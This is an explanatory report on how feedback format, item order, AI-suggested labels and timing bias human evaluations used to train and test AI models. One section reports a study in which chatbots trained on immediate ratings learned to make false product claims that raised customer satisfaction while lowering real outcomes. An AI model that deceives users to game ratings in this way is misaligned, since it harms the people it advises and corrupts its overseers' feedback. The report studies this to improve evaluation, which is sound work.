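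Sliders offer the most points of any scale. *How continuous is continuous enough?* describes the same trade-off for them as for other scales, in which too few points blur real differences and too many add effort and error. Studies of machine-written text tend to favor finer scales than the survey advice does. The grading-scale study by Li and colleagues cites earlier work in which people judging such text agreed more on continuous or fine-grained scales than on coarse ones. Kagrecha and colleagues also cite a study in which nearly continuous feedback led to more accurate reward functions than yes/no feedback. A developer can round slider scores later if the extra precision turns out to be noise, but can't recover finer detail from scores collected on a three-point scale.

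### What a tie means

Comparison forms differ in whether they let evaluators record a tie. Lambert shows an eight-point scale from Anthropic's early work that has four degrees of preference for each answer and no neutral option, so an evaluator who sees no difference has to guess.

Instructions can discourage ties almost as effectively. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), educators compared 30 pairs of tutoring dialogues on four qualities. They could choose "Both are Equal" but were told to do so only when absolutely necessary. The first five educators listed chose it 5 times in 600 judgments. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that roughly 30% to 40% of the votes in three datasets from the public website Arena were ties. The tasks were different and every educator received the instruction, so its exact effect is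 unknown, but it probably explains much of the gap.

Rating systems usually treat a tie as a sign that two models are equally good, and move their ratings closer together. Tang and colleagues doubt this. When they updated the ratings without counting ties, the systems predicted later votes better, by a relative 1% to 3%, even though some of those votes were ties. They also had GPT-4.1 rate 3,000 of the users' questions for difficulty and objectivity. The easiest questions were 37% more likely to end in a tie, and the most objective ones 35% more likely. If someone asks for the capital of France, for example, a weak model and a strong one will both say Paris. How close the two models' ratings were had almost no effect on the chance of a tie.

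*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which also uses Arena votes, found instead that ties are more common between closely matched models. The typical pair of models tied in 11.4% of votes, compared with 21.1% for closely matched pairs, and pairs with a wider winning margin tended to have fewer ties (a correlation of −0.575). The studies may have counted different votes as ties. Arena has offered separate buttons for a tie and for two bad answers, and counting both as ties would raise the total and weaken its link with how closely matched the models are. One study also measured closeness by the models' overall ratings, and the other by the votes between the two models. Easy questions and similar models probably both produce ties, in proportions that depend on what users ask.

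Developers often drop ties before training a reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did for InstructGPT. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) instead uses an extension of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + θ × exp(−(rA − rB)))

The formula for the probability that B wins is the same with the scores swapped, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. θ measures how readily people call a tie. When θ is 1, ties never happen and the formula is the ordinary one. If θ is 2 and A leads by one point, A wins 57.6% of the time, B wins 15.5%, and 26.9% are ties. If a developer drops the ties, A wins 78.8% of the remaining votes, which the ordinary formula converts to a lead of 1.3 points. Counting each tie as half a win for each side gives a lead of 0.9. Two response forms that differ only in how freely people can call a tie would therefore lead to different learned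 rewards for the same preferences.

A tie button doesn't separate "these are equally good", which describes the answers, from "I can't tell", which describes the evaluator. Christiano and colleagues, who asked people to compare video clips, had a button for each. In training, they counted an equal pair as half a win for each clip and left out pairs that people could not compare. A "can't tell" button also lets hurried evaluators skip comparisons they could have made, so a developer who adds one should watch for people who use it far more than others do on the same items.

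### Five versions of one labeling screen

Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, tested how the layout of a labeling screen affects the labels and the models trained on them. They recruited 917 people in the United States to label 3,000 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Everyone read the same definitions and examples, then used one of five versions of the task, assigned at random. Three people labeled each tweet in each version. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, on each version's labels and tested it on other tweets with labels from all five. Accuracy in the table averages the model's accuracy on tweets with the label and its accuracy on tweets without it, so chance is 50%.

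| Version | Labeled offensive | Labeled hate speech | Model accuracy, offensive | Model accuracy, hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive first | 58.5% | 28.2% | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive | 54.4% | 33.5% | 79.7% | 70.1% |
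| E: all tweets for offensive, then all again for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The share of hate speech labels varied by 6.7 percentage points across versions, and the share of offensive labels by 7.4, even though the tweets and definitions were the same. The single-screen version produced the fewest of both. Kern and colleagues suspect it is also the most common in practice, because it takes the fewest clicks.

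The models' accuracy varied less, by two or three points. A model did no better on test labels from its own version than on labels from the others. But training on the single screen's labels led to different predictions about offensive language. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the predictions of the other four models agreed with one another at 0.86 to 0.90, but with those of the single-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75.

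The experiment doesn't show why the single screen stands out. People may have ticked one box and moved on, or seeing both labels together may have made them think harder about the difference. The hate speech button always came first, and the researchers regret not adding a version with the buttons reversed. They also can't tell which version is right, because there is no definitive set of correct labels for hate speech. Smaller differences between versions would have been more reassuring, but a version isn't better just because people applied the labels more or less often.

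Even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A single screen produced fewer offensive labels than separate screens in Kern and colleagues' study, but more in a 2022 precursor they describe (40.0%, compared with 35.4% and 33.8%). A developer therefore can't correct for a single screen by adding a few points to the totals.

In both studies, people judged tweets written by other people. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* reports that, for machine-written text, people's answers on different criteria are less correlated when they give them in separate tasks. When the questions share a screen, an impression of fluency can affect the accuracy score. Separate tasks cost more because someone has to read each text several times.

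*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) repeated the tweet experiment with seven AI models in place of people. The models gave nearly the same labels each time they saw the same version, but changed many of them when the version changed. Their totals varied between versions 1.4 times as much as people's for offensive language and 1.9 times as much for hate speech, though the models and people didn't see identical versions. Asking for both labels together lowered people's share of offensive labels by about 6 percentage points but raised the models' share by 2.7. So a developer can't rely on AI models to predict how a new screen will affect human evaluators.

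Kern and colleagues advise using several versions of a screen instead of one. Layout still influences the answers, but no single layout's quirks affect the whole dataset, and comparing the versions shows how large the layout effects are.

### Answers that appear all at once

How an answer arrives on the screen is also part of the format. Lambert mentions that people may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it replies too fast. *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports a case of this on compar:IA, a public website run by the French government where visitors see two anonymous chatbots answer a prompt and vote for one.

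In March 2026, the site began storing answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the site chose at random whether to replay a stored answer or have the model write a new one. New answers streamed onto the screen as the model wrote them. The developers meant replays to look the same, but a software bug made them appear in a median of 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for new answers.

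When visitors picked a winner between a replay and a new answer, they chose the replay only 22% of the time. Differences in the texts might have explained this, so Chen and colleagues also examined 265 stored texts that had received votes in both forms. The same text won 57% of its votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared at once. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap is roughly 1.2 reward points.

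Visitors explained their votes as if they had judged the content. When a text appeared all at once, they were 23 percentage points less likely to call it complete and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. A developer who asked evaluators for their reasons would not learn that the way the text appeared had affected their votes.

People may value work they can watch, or they may find text easier to follow when it appears gradually. The study can't distinguish between these explanations, but it shows that contrast with the neighboring answer plays a part. Answers normally received a thumbs-up 5.6% of the time. The rate was 3.0 percentage points lower for a replay next to a streaming answer, and 1.4 points lower for a replay next to another replay.

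Streaming an answer more slowly did not make it more likely to win. Chen and colleagues used days when a model's provider was busy to study 324,029 conversations in which both answers streamed. They estimate that doubling the time an answer took would change its chance of winning by between −5.4 and +1.4 percentage points. It would also lower the share of visitors who ask a second question by 1.3 points, from a base of 23%. But in a laboratory study they cite, people who waited 9 or 20 seconds for an answer to begin considered it more thoughtful than did people who waited 2 seconds. That study delayed only the first word, which may explain the difference.

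The replay result is based on 1,005 votes, many of them on short prompts that students and other visitors entered repeatedly. The ten most common prompts account for 62% of the answers in the draw. But the penalty was at least as large for long answers as for short ones, so it isn't limited to trivia.

Paid evaluators often read answers that a model wrote in advance. If both answers in a comparison appear in full immediately, most of the penalty for showing them that way should cancel out, though it could still lower absolute ratings. The risk of bias is greatest when a developer compares a live model with stored answers from an older one. The new model would then gain votes merely because evaluators see its answers appear as they are generated.

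## How do item order and AI suggestions change judgments?

Evaluators may judge an answer differently depending on what appears beside it on the screen and what they saw earlier. They have usually just judged several other items, and some labeling tools also show them an AI's suggested verdict before they give their own.

### The pull of an earlier number

*Anchoring* is the tendency of a judgment to shift toward a value or suggestion seen earlier. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number between 0 and 100. They said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25 among people whose wheel stopped at 10, and 45 among those whose wheel stopped at 65. Paying people for accuracy did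 not reduce the gap.

An anchor can also come from a person's own unfinished calculation. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 among those who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 among those who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups apparently multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted too little from the result.

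Anchoring of this kind could make an AI agent's plan look safer than it is. Suppose a plan has ten steps, each with an independent 95% chance of working. An evaluator who starts from 95% and lowers it a little might give the whole plan an 85% chance, but the true figure is 0.95^10, or about 60%. Tversky and Kahneman cite a betting experiment that fits this pattern. People preferred a bet with a 48% chance, drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, to a simple bet with a 50% chance.

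Anchoring is well established. FORRT's entry on *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* lists a successful replication by the Many Labs project. Psychologists have had more difficulty explaining why anchoring happens.

### Two explanations of anchoring

Tversky and Kahneman proposed that anchoring occurs because people start at the anchor and adjust, but stop too early. Suppose an AI has scored an essay at 9 out of 10, and an evaluator would consider anything from 4 to 7 reasonable. The evaluator moves down from 9 and stops at 7, the first score that seems plausible. If the AI's score had been 2, the evaluator would have moved up and stopped at 4.

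This can't fully explain anchoring, because plausible anchors also work. Strack and Mussweiler (1997), in *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect*, cite a study in which asking prices between $65,900 and $83,900 influenced estimates of a house's value. Its actual listing price was $74,900, so people had no obvious reason to move away from any of these figures.

Strack and Mussweiler proposed instead that people test whether the anchor could be right, and so think mostly of evidence that fits it. An evaluator who sees a 9 would look for the essay's strengths and then have them in mind when choosing a score. To test this, they asked 32 students, for example, whether the Brandenburg Gate is taller or shorter than 150 meters, or than 25 meters. The high and low anchors produced estimates 1.75 standard deviations apart when the next question was also about height, but only 0.24 apart when it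 was about width. If the effect came only from having the number in mind, it should have been about equal for both questions.

Each combination of anchor and question had only eight students, and later tests have provided little support for the theory. FORRT's entry on *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, a related study, lists one replication, which failed.

The adjustment account also has problems. If people stop adjusting too early, those with less time should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested this prediction in four studies with 898 people and found no effect of time pressure in any of them. In the last study, a seven-second limit cut the average response time from 9.9 to 4.2 seconds, but the anchors had about as much influence as they did without the limit.

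In two of the four studies, people answered on a visual scale or chose between two options instead of typing a number, and anchoring largely disappeared. People who evaluate AI also mostly answer by clicking and dragging, so an irrelevant number may affect them less than it affected participants in the classic experiments.

Simmons and colleagues (2010) consider the two accounts complementary. They found that people do adjust but are often unsure in which direction. Röseler and colleagues still favor some form of adjustment, with people moving back and forth. A developer would therefore need to test each remedy derived from either theory, such as giving evaluators more time.

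### Judging one item after another

An earlier item can also push the judgment of a later one in the opposite direction, which is called a *contrast effect*. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), people scored how subjective each text was. One scorer noticed that they tended to give a text a lower score when it followed several highly subjective texts than when it followed more objective ones. Similarly, an evaluator who has just read five very bad chatbot answers may be generous to a mediocre sixth.

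Strack and Mussweiler's theory offers one explanation for why the two effects run in opposite directions. A suggestion about the item itself brings relevant evidence to mind, which draws the judgment toward the suggestion. When the earlier information is about something different enough, people may instead compare the item with it, which would push the judgment away.

One person's remark is weak evidence, but the Estonian developers cite reports of sequence effects in other labeling tasks, including ratings of emotional intensity and of product reviews. *Order effects in annotation tasks* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2024), which they also cite, found that item order changed people's labels for hate speech and offensive language.

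Contrast matters most for absolute ratings. If a run of bad answers makes an evaluator lenient, both answers in the next pairwise comparison benefit, and the choice between them may not change. With ratings, the error depends on how the developer orders the answers. If evaluators score all of an old model's answers in the morning and all of a new model's in the afternoon, any contrast with the morning's answers, along with any tiredness, becomes part of the measured difference between the models.

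The order of questions about a single item can also matter. Kern and colleagues report that in the 2022 precursor to their study of labeling screens, people labeled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came after the question about offensive language. The larger experiment a year later found gaps in the same direction, but of only 1.4 and 1.7 percentage points. Question order had no consistent effect on offensive-language labels, so people weren't simply using whichever label they saw first.

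### Which answer comes first

When evaluators compare two answers, the one they read first could serve as an anchor for the second. If the first answer gives the wrong date for a treaty, a correct date in the second may look like the mistake. Yan and colleagues found that survey respondents slightly favor the options at the start of a scale. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) cites evidence that AI models' labels can depend on the order of the choices in a prompt. Neither finding shows how much order affects people comparing AI answers, but a developer can measure this by swapping the answers' positions.

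One way is to add a bonus, *b*, for the first position to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(first answer wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_first − r_second + b)))

Suppose answer A wins 70% of its comparisons with B when A comes first, and 52% when A comes second. The formula converts these to apparent leads of 0.85 and 0.08 points. The average, 0.46, is A's real lead, and half the difference, 0.38, is the advantage of coming first.

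If A had always come first, the reward model would have learned a lead of 0.85, nearly twice the real one. Randomizing the positions gives A 61% of the votes overall, or a lead of 0.45, which is close to correct. The individual votes remain biased, though, so if each pair receives only one vote, as is common, position still decides some close comparisons.

### When the AI suggests the label

A suggestion about an item influences judgments of it much more than neighboring items do, because the suggestion gives the evaluator an answer. Schroeder and colleagues measured this influence in an experiment with 410 people and more than 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from group conversations in New York about the COVID-19 pandemic. People marked which of 20 themes each excerpt mentioned, such as advice from family or mistrust of the vaccine.

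The control group saw only the excerpt and the questions. Three other groups also saw labels suggested by GPT-4, each in a different form: a line of text, text marked as coming from AI, or options already highlighted on the form. Five people labeled each excerpt in each version. The table shows the share of GPT-4's labels that people also chose, with the range across the three presentations.

| People who chose the AI's label | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
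|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Majority voting makes the shift look larger than it was for individuals. If everyone had a 45% chance of choosing a suggested label, a majority of five people would choose it 41% of the time. If each person's chance rose to 70%, a majority would choose it 84% of the time. The real labels varied more than this calculation assumes, but an individual change of roughly 25 percentage points would be enough to explain the shift. That is still a big change, and developers who use majority votes get labels that shift even more.

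People took longer with the AI suggestions, spending 66 to 79 seconds per excerpt compared with 54 seconds without them, although part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did no better on the test questions that Schroeder and colleagues had mixed in. Across all groups, people failed these questions 11.6% of the time.

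Telling people that the labels came from AI made little difference to how helpful they found the labels. Unanimous agreement with GPT-4 was most common on the form with highlighted options, at 38%. Agreement rose because everyone had seen the same suggestion, yet developers often treat agreement between evaluators as a sign of quality.

### Marking the AI with its own answers

Schroeder and colleagues then treated the majority labels as correct and scored the AI against them using weighted F1. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the AI's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found.

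| Answer key | GPT-4's score | Llama's score |
|---|---|---|
| People without suggestions | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| People who had seen that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The models were the same in both rows. The AI suggested labels and people adopted many of them, so the AI scored higher when its labels were compared with theirs. On one theme, trust in community organizations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82. A developer who saw only the second row would conclude that the model was nearly ready to work alone.

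The suggestions also changed what the labels seemed to show about New Yorkers. Without suggestions, majorities labeled only four excerpts as describing someone who had based a health decision on data. With GPT-4's suggestions shown as text, they labeled 19. The study's appendix indicates that GPT-4 had used this label only 12 times. If that count is right, some people must have started applying it to excerpts where GPT-4 had not.

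Many organizations have people review an AI's labels and then treat the approved ones as human judgments. Testing the same AI on those labels comes close to testing it on labels it wrote, which Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge nobody would do deliberately. Testing a different model doesn't fully solve the problem. Llama scored 0.62 when GPT-4's labels were the answer key, compared with 0.44 when the labels came from unassisted people. An answer key influenced by one AI may therefore also favor another that makes similar judgments.

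The experiment can't show whether the suggestions made the labels worse. Deciding whether an excerpt is about trust is partly a matter of opinion, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included themes that tired readers had missed. Researchers need a task with right answers to find out how often people accept wrong suggestions.

### Checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) used such a task in *Bias in the Loop*, asking 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI. Is this correct?" (A scope is a category of emissions, such as those from a company's own operations or from the electricity it buys.) The researchers wrote the statements themselves to control the mistakes, and experts had already established the right figures.

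Everyone checked ten tables. Beck and colleagues varied three features independently, which made eight versions of the task (a 2 × 2 × 2 design):

| Feature | One half | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| After rejecting a figure | Had to enter the correct one | Just moved on |
| First three AI figures | All right | All wrong |
| Bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | Offered | Not offered |

The results come from the last seven tables, which were the same for everyone. The AI figure was wrong in four of them and right in three.

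People rejected fewer of the AI's figures when they had to enter a replacement. The extra work seems to have discouraged them. They missed more of the AI's mistakes, as the researchers had predicted, but also rejected fewer correct figures. Accuracy was slightly higher when a replacement was required, at 68% compared with 66%, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for people's characteristics. The abstract's warning that required corrections made people accept wrong suggestions therefore covers only part of the result.

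A single difficult table may have contributed to this. The AI's figure for BlackBerry was technically right, but only 21% of people accepted it, because recognizing this required specialist knowledge. If it was one of the three correct figures among the last seven tables, it produced many of the mistaken rejections, and anything that made people less willing to reject figures would have improved their scores. If the correct figures had been easier to recognize, requiring corrections might have lowered accuracy.

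The accuracy of the first three figures had no clear effect on later answers. Beck and colleagues suggest that people either already had firm views about AI or checked each table from scratch. Another possible explanation is that people who missed the early mistakes had no reason to trust the AI less. The bonus didn't help either, possibly because it was small and only one person in ten could win it.

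The kind of mistake did matter. People caught 82% of the figures with a misspelled or invented number and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. When they had to apply the definitions to see that a figure was wrong, they caught only 31%. This suggests that better motivation can only help so much, since trying harder doesn't help people who don't understand the rule.

### Are skeptical evaluators better?

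Some participants completed a survey about AI and automation before the task. Those with more negative attitudes were more accurate because they missed fewer of the AI's mistakes, though they also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitude the strongest predictor of performance. However, they had survey answers from only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants. They also could not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between skeptics and enthusiasts may explain part of the result.

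The mix of tables also favored skeptics, because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. Someone who rejected every figure would have been right 57% of the time, compared with 43% for someone who accepted them all.

| | Skeptic | Enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong figures caught | 75% | 60% |
| Right figures accepted | 65% | 75% |
| Accuracy when 4 in 7 figures are wrong | 71% | 66% |
| Accuracy when 1 in 50 figures is wrong | 65% | 75% |

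The skeptic is more accurate overall only if more than 40% of the AI's figures are wrong. A developer whose model makes few mistakes should therefore not hire skeptics to improve overall accuracy. The developer might still want skeptics if a missed mistake does far more harm than a false alarm, as when an agent is about to delete customer records.

### Anchoring or sensible deference?

Following a suggestion can be reasonable rather than biased. If an AI has been right on 95 of the last 100 tables, an evaluator who is unsure about the next one should lean toward its answer. Research on anchoring sometimes mixes bias with reasonable use of information. In one of Röseler and colleagues' studies, people estimated the lengths of rivers after a truthful hint that the river was longer or shorter than some number, so it made sense to take the number into account.

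Neither of the two experiments on AI suggestions can separate harmful anchoring from deference. Schroeder and colleagues included a group that saw no suggestions, but they had no right answers to check the judgments against. Beck and colleagues did have right answers, but they regret that everyone in their experiment saw suggestions. People who missed the difficult mistakes in those suggestions might have made the same mistakes on their own.

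An experiment that combined both features would show when suggestions help. Suppose evaluators are right about 75% of items on their own, 90% with a correct suggestion and 45% with a wrong one. If the AI is right a fraction *q* of the time, their accuracy with suggestions is

q × 90% + (1 − q) × 45%

This comes to 88% for an AI that is right 95% of the time and 67.5% for one that is right half the time. The suggestions improve accuracy when the AI is right more than two-thirds of the time.

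The average alone doesn't show why people follow suggestions. To find out, researchers would have to vary how reliable the AI is and either tell people or let them discover it. People who defer sensibly should follow an unreliable AI less, so those who follow it just as much as a reliable one are probably anchoring or not checking. The clearest test would use suggestions that people know are random, like the numbers on the wheel of fortune, because there is no sensible reason to follow those.

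Beck and colleagues came closest to varying reliability by manipulating the first three figures, but people got no feedback on their answers, so the null result fits either explanation. Schroeder and colleagues found that people liked the suggestions equally well with and without the AI label, but people may not have cared about the source, or they may have guessed it.

The distinction doesn't matter for some purposes. A developer who wants accurate training labels can welcome deference to a good model, but one who wants to test that model needs judgments that don't depend on it, because even sensible deference would hide the model's mistakes.

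### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Simple remedies have performed poorly. An experiment with 48 people suggested that warning people about anchoring helps, but Norris (2019) repeated it with three groups of about 200 and found no consistent benefit. FORRT's entry on *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists another failed attempt to show that warnings help. Paying people for accuracy didn't reduce anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, and it didn't reduce mistakes in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Time pressure didn't strengthen anchoring, so more time may not weaken it. However, people who spent longer checking emissions figures did catch more mistakes.

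Random order is easy to justify for both items and positions. It prevents order effects from repeatedly helping or hurting the same items, though one item can still affect the next. Evaluators also disagree more because each person judges an item in a different context, as the Estonian developers suspected in their data. Developers should also record the order each person saw. Beck and colleagues couldn't study order effects because their software hadn't saved it.

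Some experimental evidence supports making suggestions as easy to reject as to accept, since people rejected fewer of them when rejecting took more work. Many approval forms make rejecting harder. For example, approving an agent's plan might take one click, while rejecting it requires a written reason. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge whether each suggestion is right and another group correct the rejected ones. They haven't tested this, and their own results suggest that it would catch more mistakes but also produce more false alarms. Asking for a short reason for either decision would also balance the effort, but would slow everyone down.

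Highlighting the AI's choice in advance seems to be the riskiest way to present a suggestion, because it produced unanimous agreement. Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the AI's confidence or several alternatives, though they did not try either. The safest way to test a model is to have people label a separate set of items without suggestions.

Evaluators could also judge first and see the suggestion second. Neither team tested this, but it would give the developer a first answer formed without the AI's suggestion, which is useful under any theory of anchoring. It may not take much longer either, since suggestions didn't make Schroeder and colleagues' participants any faster. The main risk is that people will cling to their first answer. Röseler and colleagues note that people typically give advice too little weight compared with their own opinion. A developer could check for this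 by including some items with known answers and counting how often evaluators switch from a wrong verdict to a right one after seeing the suggestion, and how often they switch from right to wrong.

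## Should evaluators judge now, predict the consequences or wait for them?

A developer can ask an evaluator three different questions about a chatbot's advice on buying a television. Asking "How good is this answer?" gets *immediate feedback*, a judgment given right after seeing an output, before its consequences are known. Asking "How will this work out for the customer?" gets a prediction. Asking "How did it work out?" gets *hindsight feedback*, a judgment given after seeing real or simulated consequences.

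Developers mostly collect immediate feedback because it is quick and cheap. That is probably fine for a poem, which has most of its effect by the time someone has finished reading it. But the value of advice about buying a television depends on how good the television the customer ends up with is.

### How an AI can gain by raising expectations

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, explain what can go wrong when evaluators judge too early. They define a user's *utility* as how well things go for the user afterward, according to the user's own preferences, with later results counting for less than earlier ones. Nobody knows this figure when the conversation ends, so any rating has to rely on an estimate of it. They distinguish two estimates:

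- The *foresight value* is the utility a person expects, given what that person believes after the conversation.
- The *hindsight value* is the utility that a separate model of the world predicts. The developer can keep the conversation hidden from this model.

The chatbot can influence the foresight value just by changing what the person believes. To measure how much this misleads people, Liang and colleagues used shopping tasks with a simple utility rule. A customer gets 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying a product without a required feature. For buying a suitable product, the customer gets the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid. If two televisions have the required 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the cheaper one is worth 1 and buying the other is worth 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

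Now suppose none of the televisions has 8K resolution. An honest chatbot tells the customer so, and the customer leaves. A dishonest chatbot claims that option C has it. The customer is 90% sure that this is true and buys C at what seems to be the best price.

| Chatbot's answer | Expected utility after the conversation | Actual utility |
|---|---|---|
| No option has 8K | 0 | 0 |
| Option C has 8K | 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 | −1 |

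The Bradley–Terry formula predicts that evaluators will prefer the dishonest answer 69% of the time if they go by their expectations and 27% of the time if they have seen the result. A reward model trained on the expectation-based preferences would learn to score the dishonest answer higher.

Asking for a prediction doesn't solve this problem. If evaluators believe the chatbot, they will sincerely predict a happy customer, however carefully they think. Asking helps only if they know something the chatbot's answer left out, such as what 8K televisions usually cost, or if the question makes them consider something they would otherwise have ignored.

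Liang and colleagues address this problem by simulating the consequences before asking for the judgment. A real or simulated customer talks to the chatbot and makes a decision. A *world model* (an AI that predicts what happens next) then simulates the result, which the evaluator sees before choosing between two chatbots. Although the chatbot can still influence what the customer buys, it can't change whether the television has 8K resolution.

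### Training on immediate and hindsight feedback

The experiments covered shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each task had three options with eight features, and a feature could be present, absent or unspecified. The chatbot saw all the details, while the customer had to ask for them. Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, on 10,000 comparisons per task. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, judged the comparisons and also played the customer.

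When the judge gave immediate feedback, the simulated customers became more satisfied during training while their utility fell. Llama-2-7B ended up with nearly perfect satisfaction ratings in the shopping task but an average utility of −0.71, so its customers would have been better off buying nothing. It was trained with an algorithm that keeps generating new answers and adjusting them to raise their reward-model scores. With an algorithm that learned from a fixed set of comparisons, utility was less negative, at −0.51. Hindsight feedback raised utility to 0.18 under both algorithms.

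Liang and colleagues then tested two versions of Llama-3-8B on 200 people in the United States. Each person got one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the two chatbots. Participants asked about the required feature or the price, read the chatbot's pre-written replies, decided whether to buy, and rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated their satisfaction again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers counted a return as regret.

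| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction at once | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction in hindsight | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have considered the two chatbots equally good. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, a customer's satisfaction didn't reliably indicate a good purchase, because these ratings had no significant correlation with utility, as they did for the other chatbot. An honest chatbot seems to make immediate ratings more informative, because a customer who hears good news from it has usually found a good product.

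### What the shopping study leaves open

None of the 200 people supplied feedback for training. To check whether the simulated judge was a fair substitute, Liang and colleagues had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the judge every time. That is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios it is compatible with a true agreement rate of about 75%. The participants in this check apparently chose between the shops without learning how their purchases had turned out, so the check supports the simulated immediate feedback more than the simulated hindsight feedback. Both chatbots were small by today's standards, and the study doesn't show to what extent stronger models would exploit immediate feedback.

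The comparison also mixes timing with information, because the people who judged in hindsight knew whether the television had 8K resolution and those who judged at once did not. The chatbot could already see that fact in a table. If the developer had shown evaluators the table, they could have caught the lie immediately, without a purchase or a simulation. Waiting is necessary only when the deciding facts don't exist yet, as with advice to change careers. For many other outputs, giving evaluators the means to check the claims would provide much of the benefit of hindsight with less time and effort.

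Hindsight can be incomplete too. In one example, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks, which two models had, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained on hindsight feedback claimed that only the $950 one was suitable. The customer bought it and got a utility of 770/950, or 0.81. An evaluator who learned only that the racks were adjustable would have been satisfied, because the result didn't reveal the cheaper model. Liang and colleagues call this *partial hindsight* and acknowledge that it can still reward a chatbot for concealing information. They also tested *oracle hindsight*, which reveals the facts about every option, although in real life people rarely find out what would have happened if they had chosen differently.

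The same gap also hides the mistakes of a chatbot that is too discouraging. In the human study, people who bought nothing received no further information, so a customer whom the chatbot had wrongly talked out of a suitable product would never have known.

### Asking what will help in the long run

Predictions are much easier to collect than real outcomes. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking evaluators to predict consequences leads to different verdicts than asking them about the present. They were trying to stop chatbots from reassuring people with personal problems when the situation calls for a challenge or practical help.

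People experienced in giving advice read descriptions of someone's problem and ranked several anonymous replies twice. For "Immediate Preference", they predicted which reply the person would most want now, considering comfort and emotional relief. For "Longer-Term Help", they predicted which reply would help the person make progress, considering things like responsibility and realistic next steps, even if it was less comforting.

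In the first study, 178 people compared a small open model, Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, with three versions of it trained to imitate human replies from online forums. People ranked each imitation above the original only 23–25% of the time for immediate preference and 25–26% of the time for longer-term help. The imitations challenged people more, but often in a cynical way, and they got worse ratings for truthfulness, tone and harm. Because they were worse in almost every respect, it made little difference whether people were asked about immediate preference or longer-term help.

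The questions gave different results for some more closely matched models. Two versions of the original model with extra instructions did about as well as the original on immediate preference, but each scored about five percentage points lower on longer-term help.

In the second study, Kumar and colleagues had a model write its own advice, using human replies only as a guide to when it should comfort, challenge or give practical help. They then trained it further on an AI judge's ratings of quality. Another 159 people compared the resulting model with the original and with versions given only one of the two kinds of training. The table shows how often each model beat a competitor.

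| Model | Immediate preference | Longer-term help |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.2% | 46.6% |
| Learned the approach only | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| Trained for quality only | 51.0% | 49.1% |
| Learned the approach, then trained for quality | 48.8% | 52.9% |

The model with both kinds of training came last on immediate preference and first on longer-term help, although most of these differences are too small to be certain. The direct comparison with the original model is clearer. People ranked the fully trained model above the original 49.5% of the time for immediate preference and 56.3% of the time for longer-term help, a gap of 6.8 percentage points (95% interval 2.7 to 11.0). A reward model trained on the immediate-preference answers would score the two models almost equally, while one trained on the longer-term answers would score the fully trained model about 0.25 points higher.

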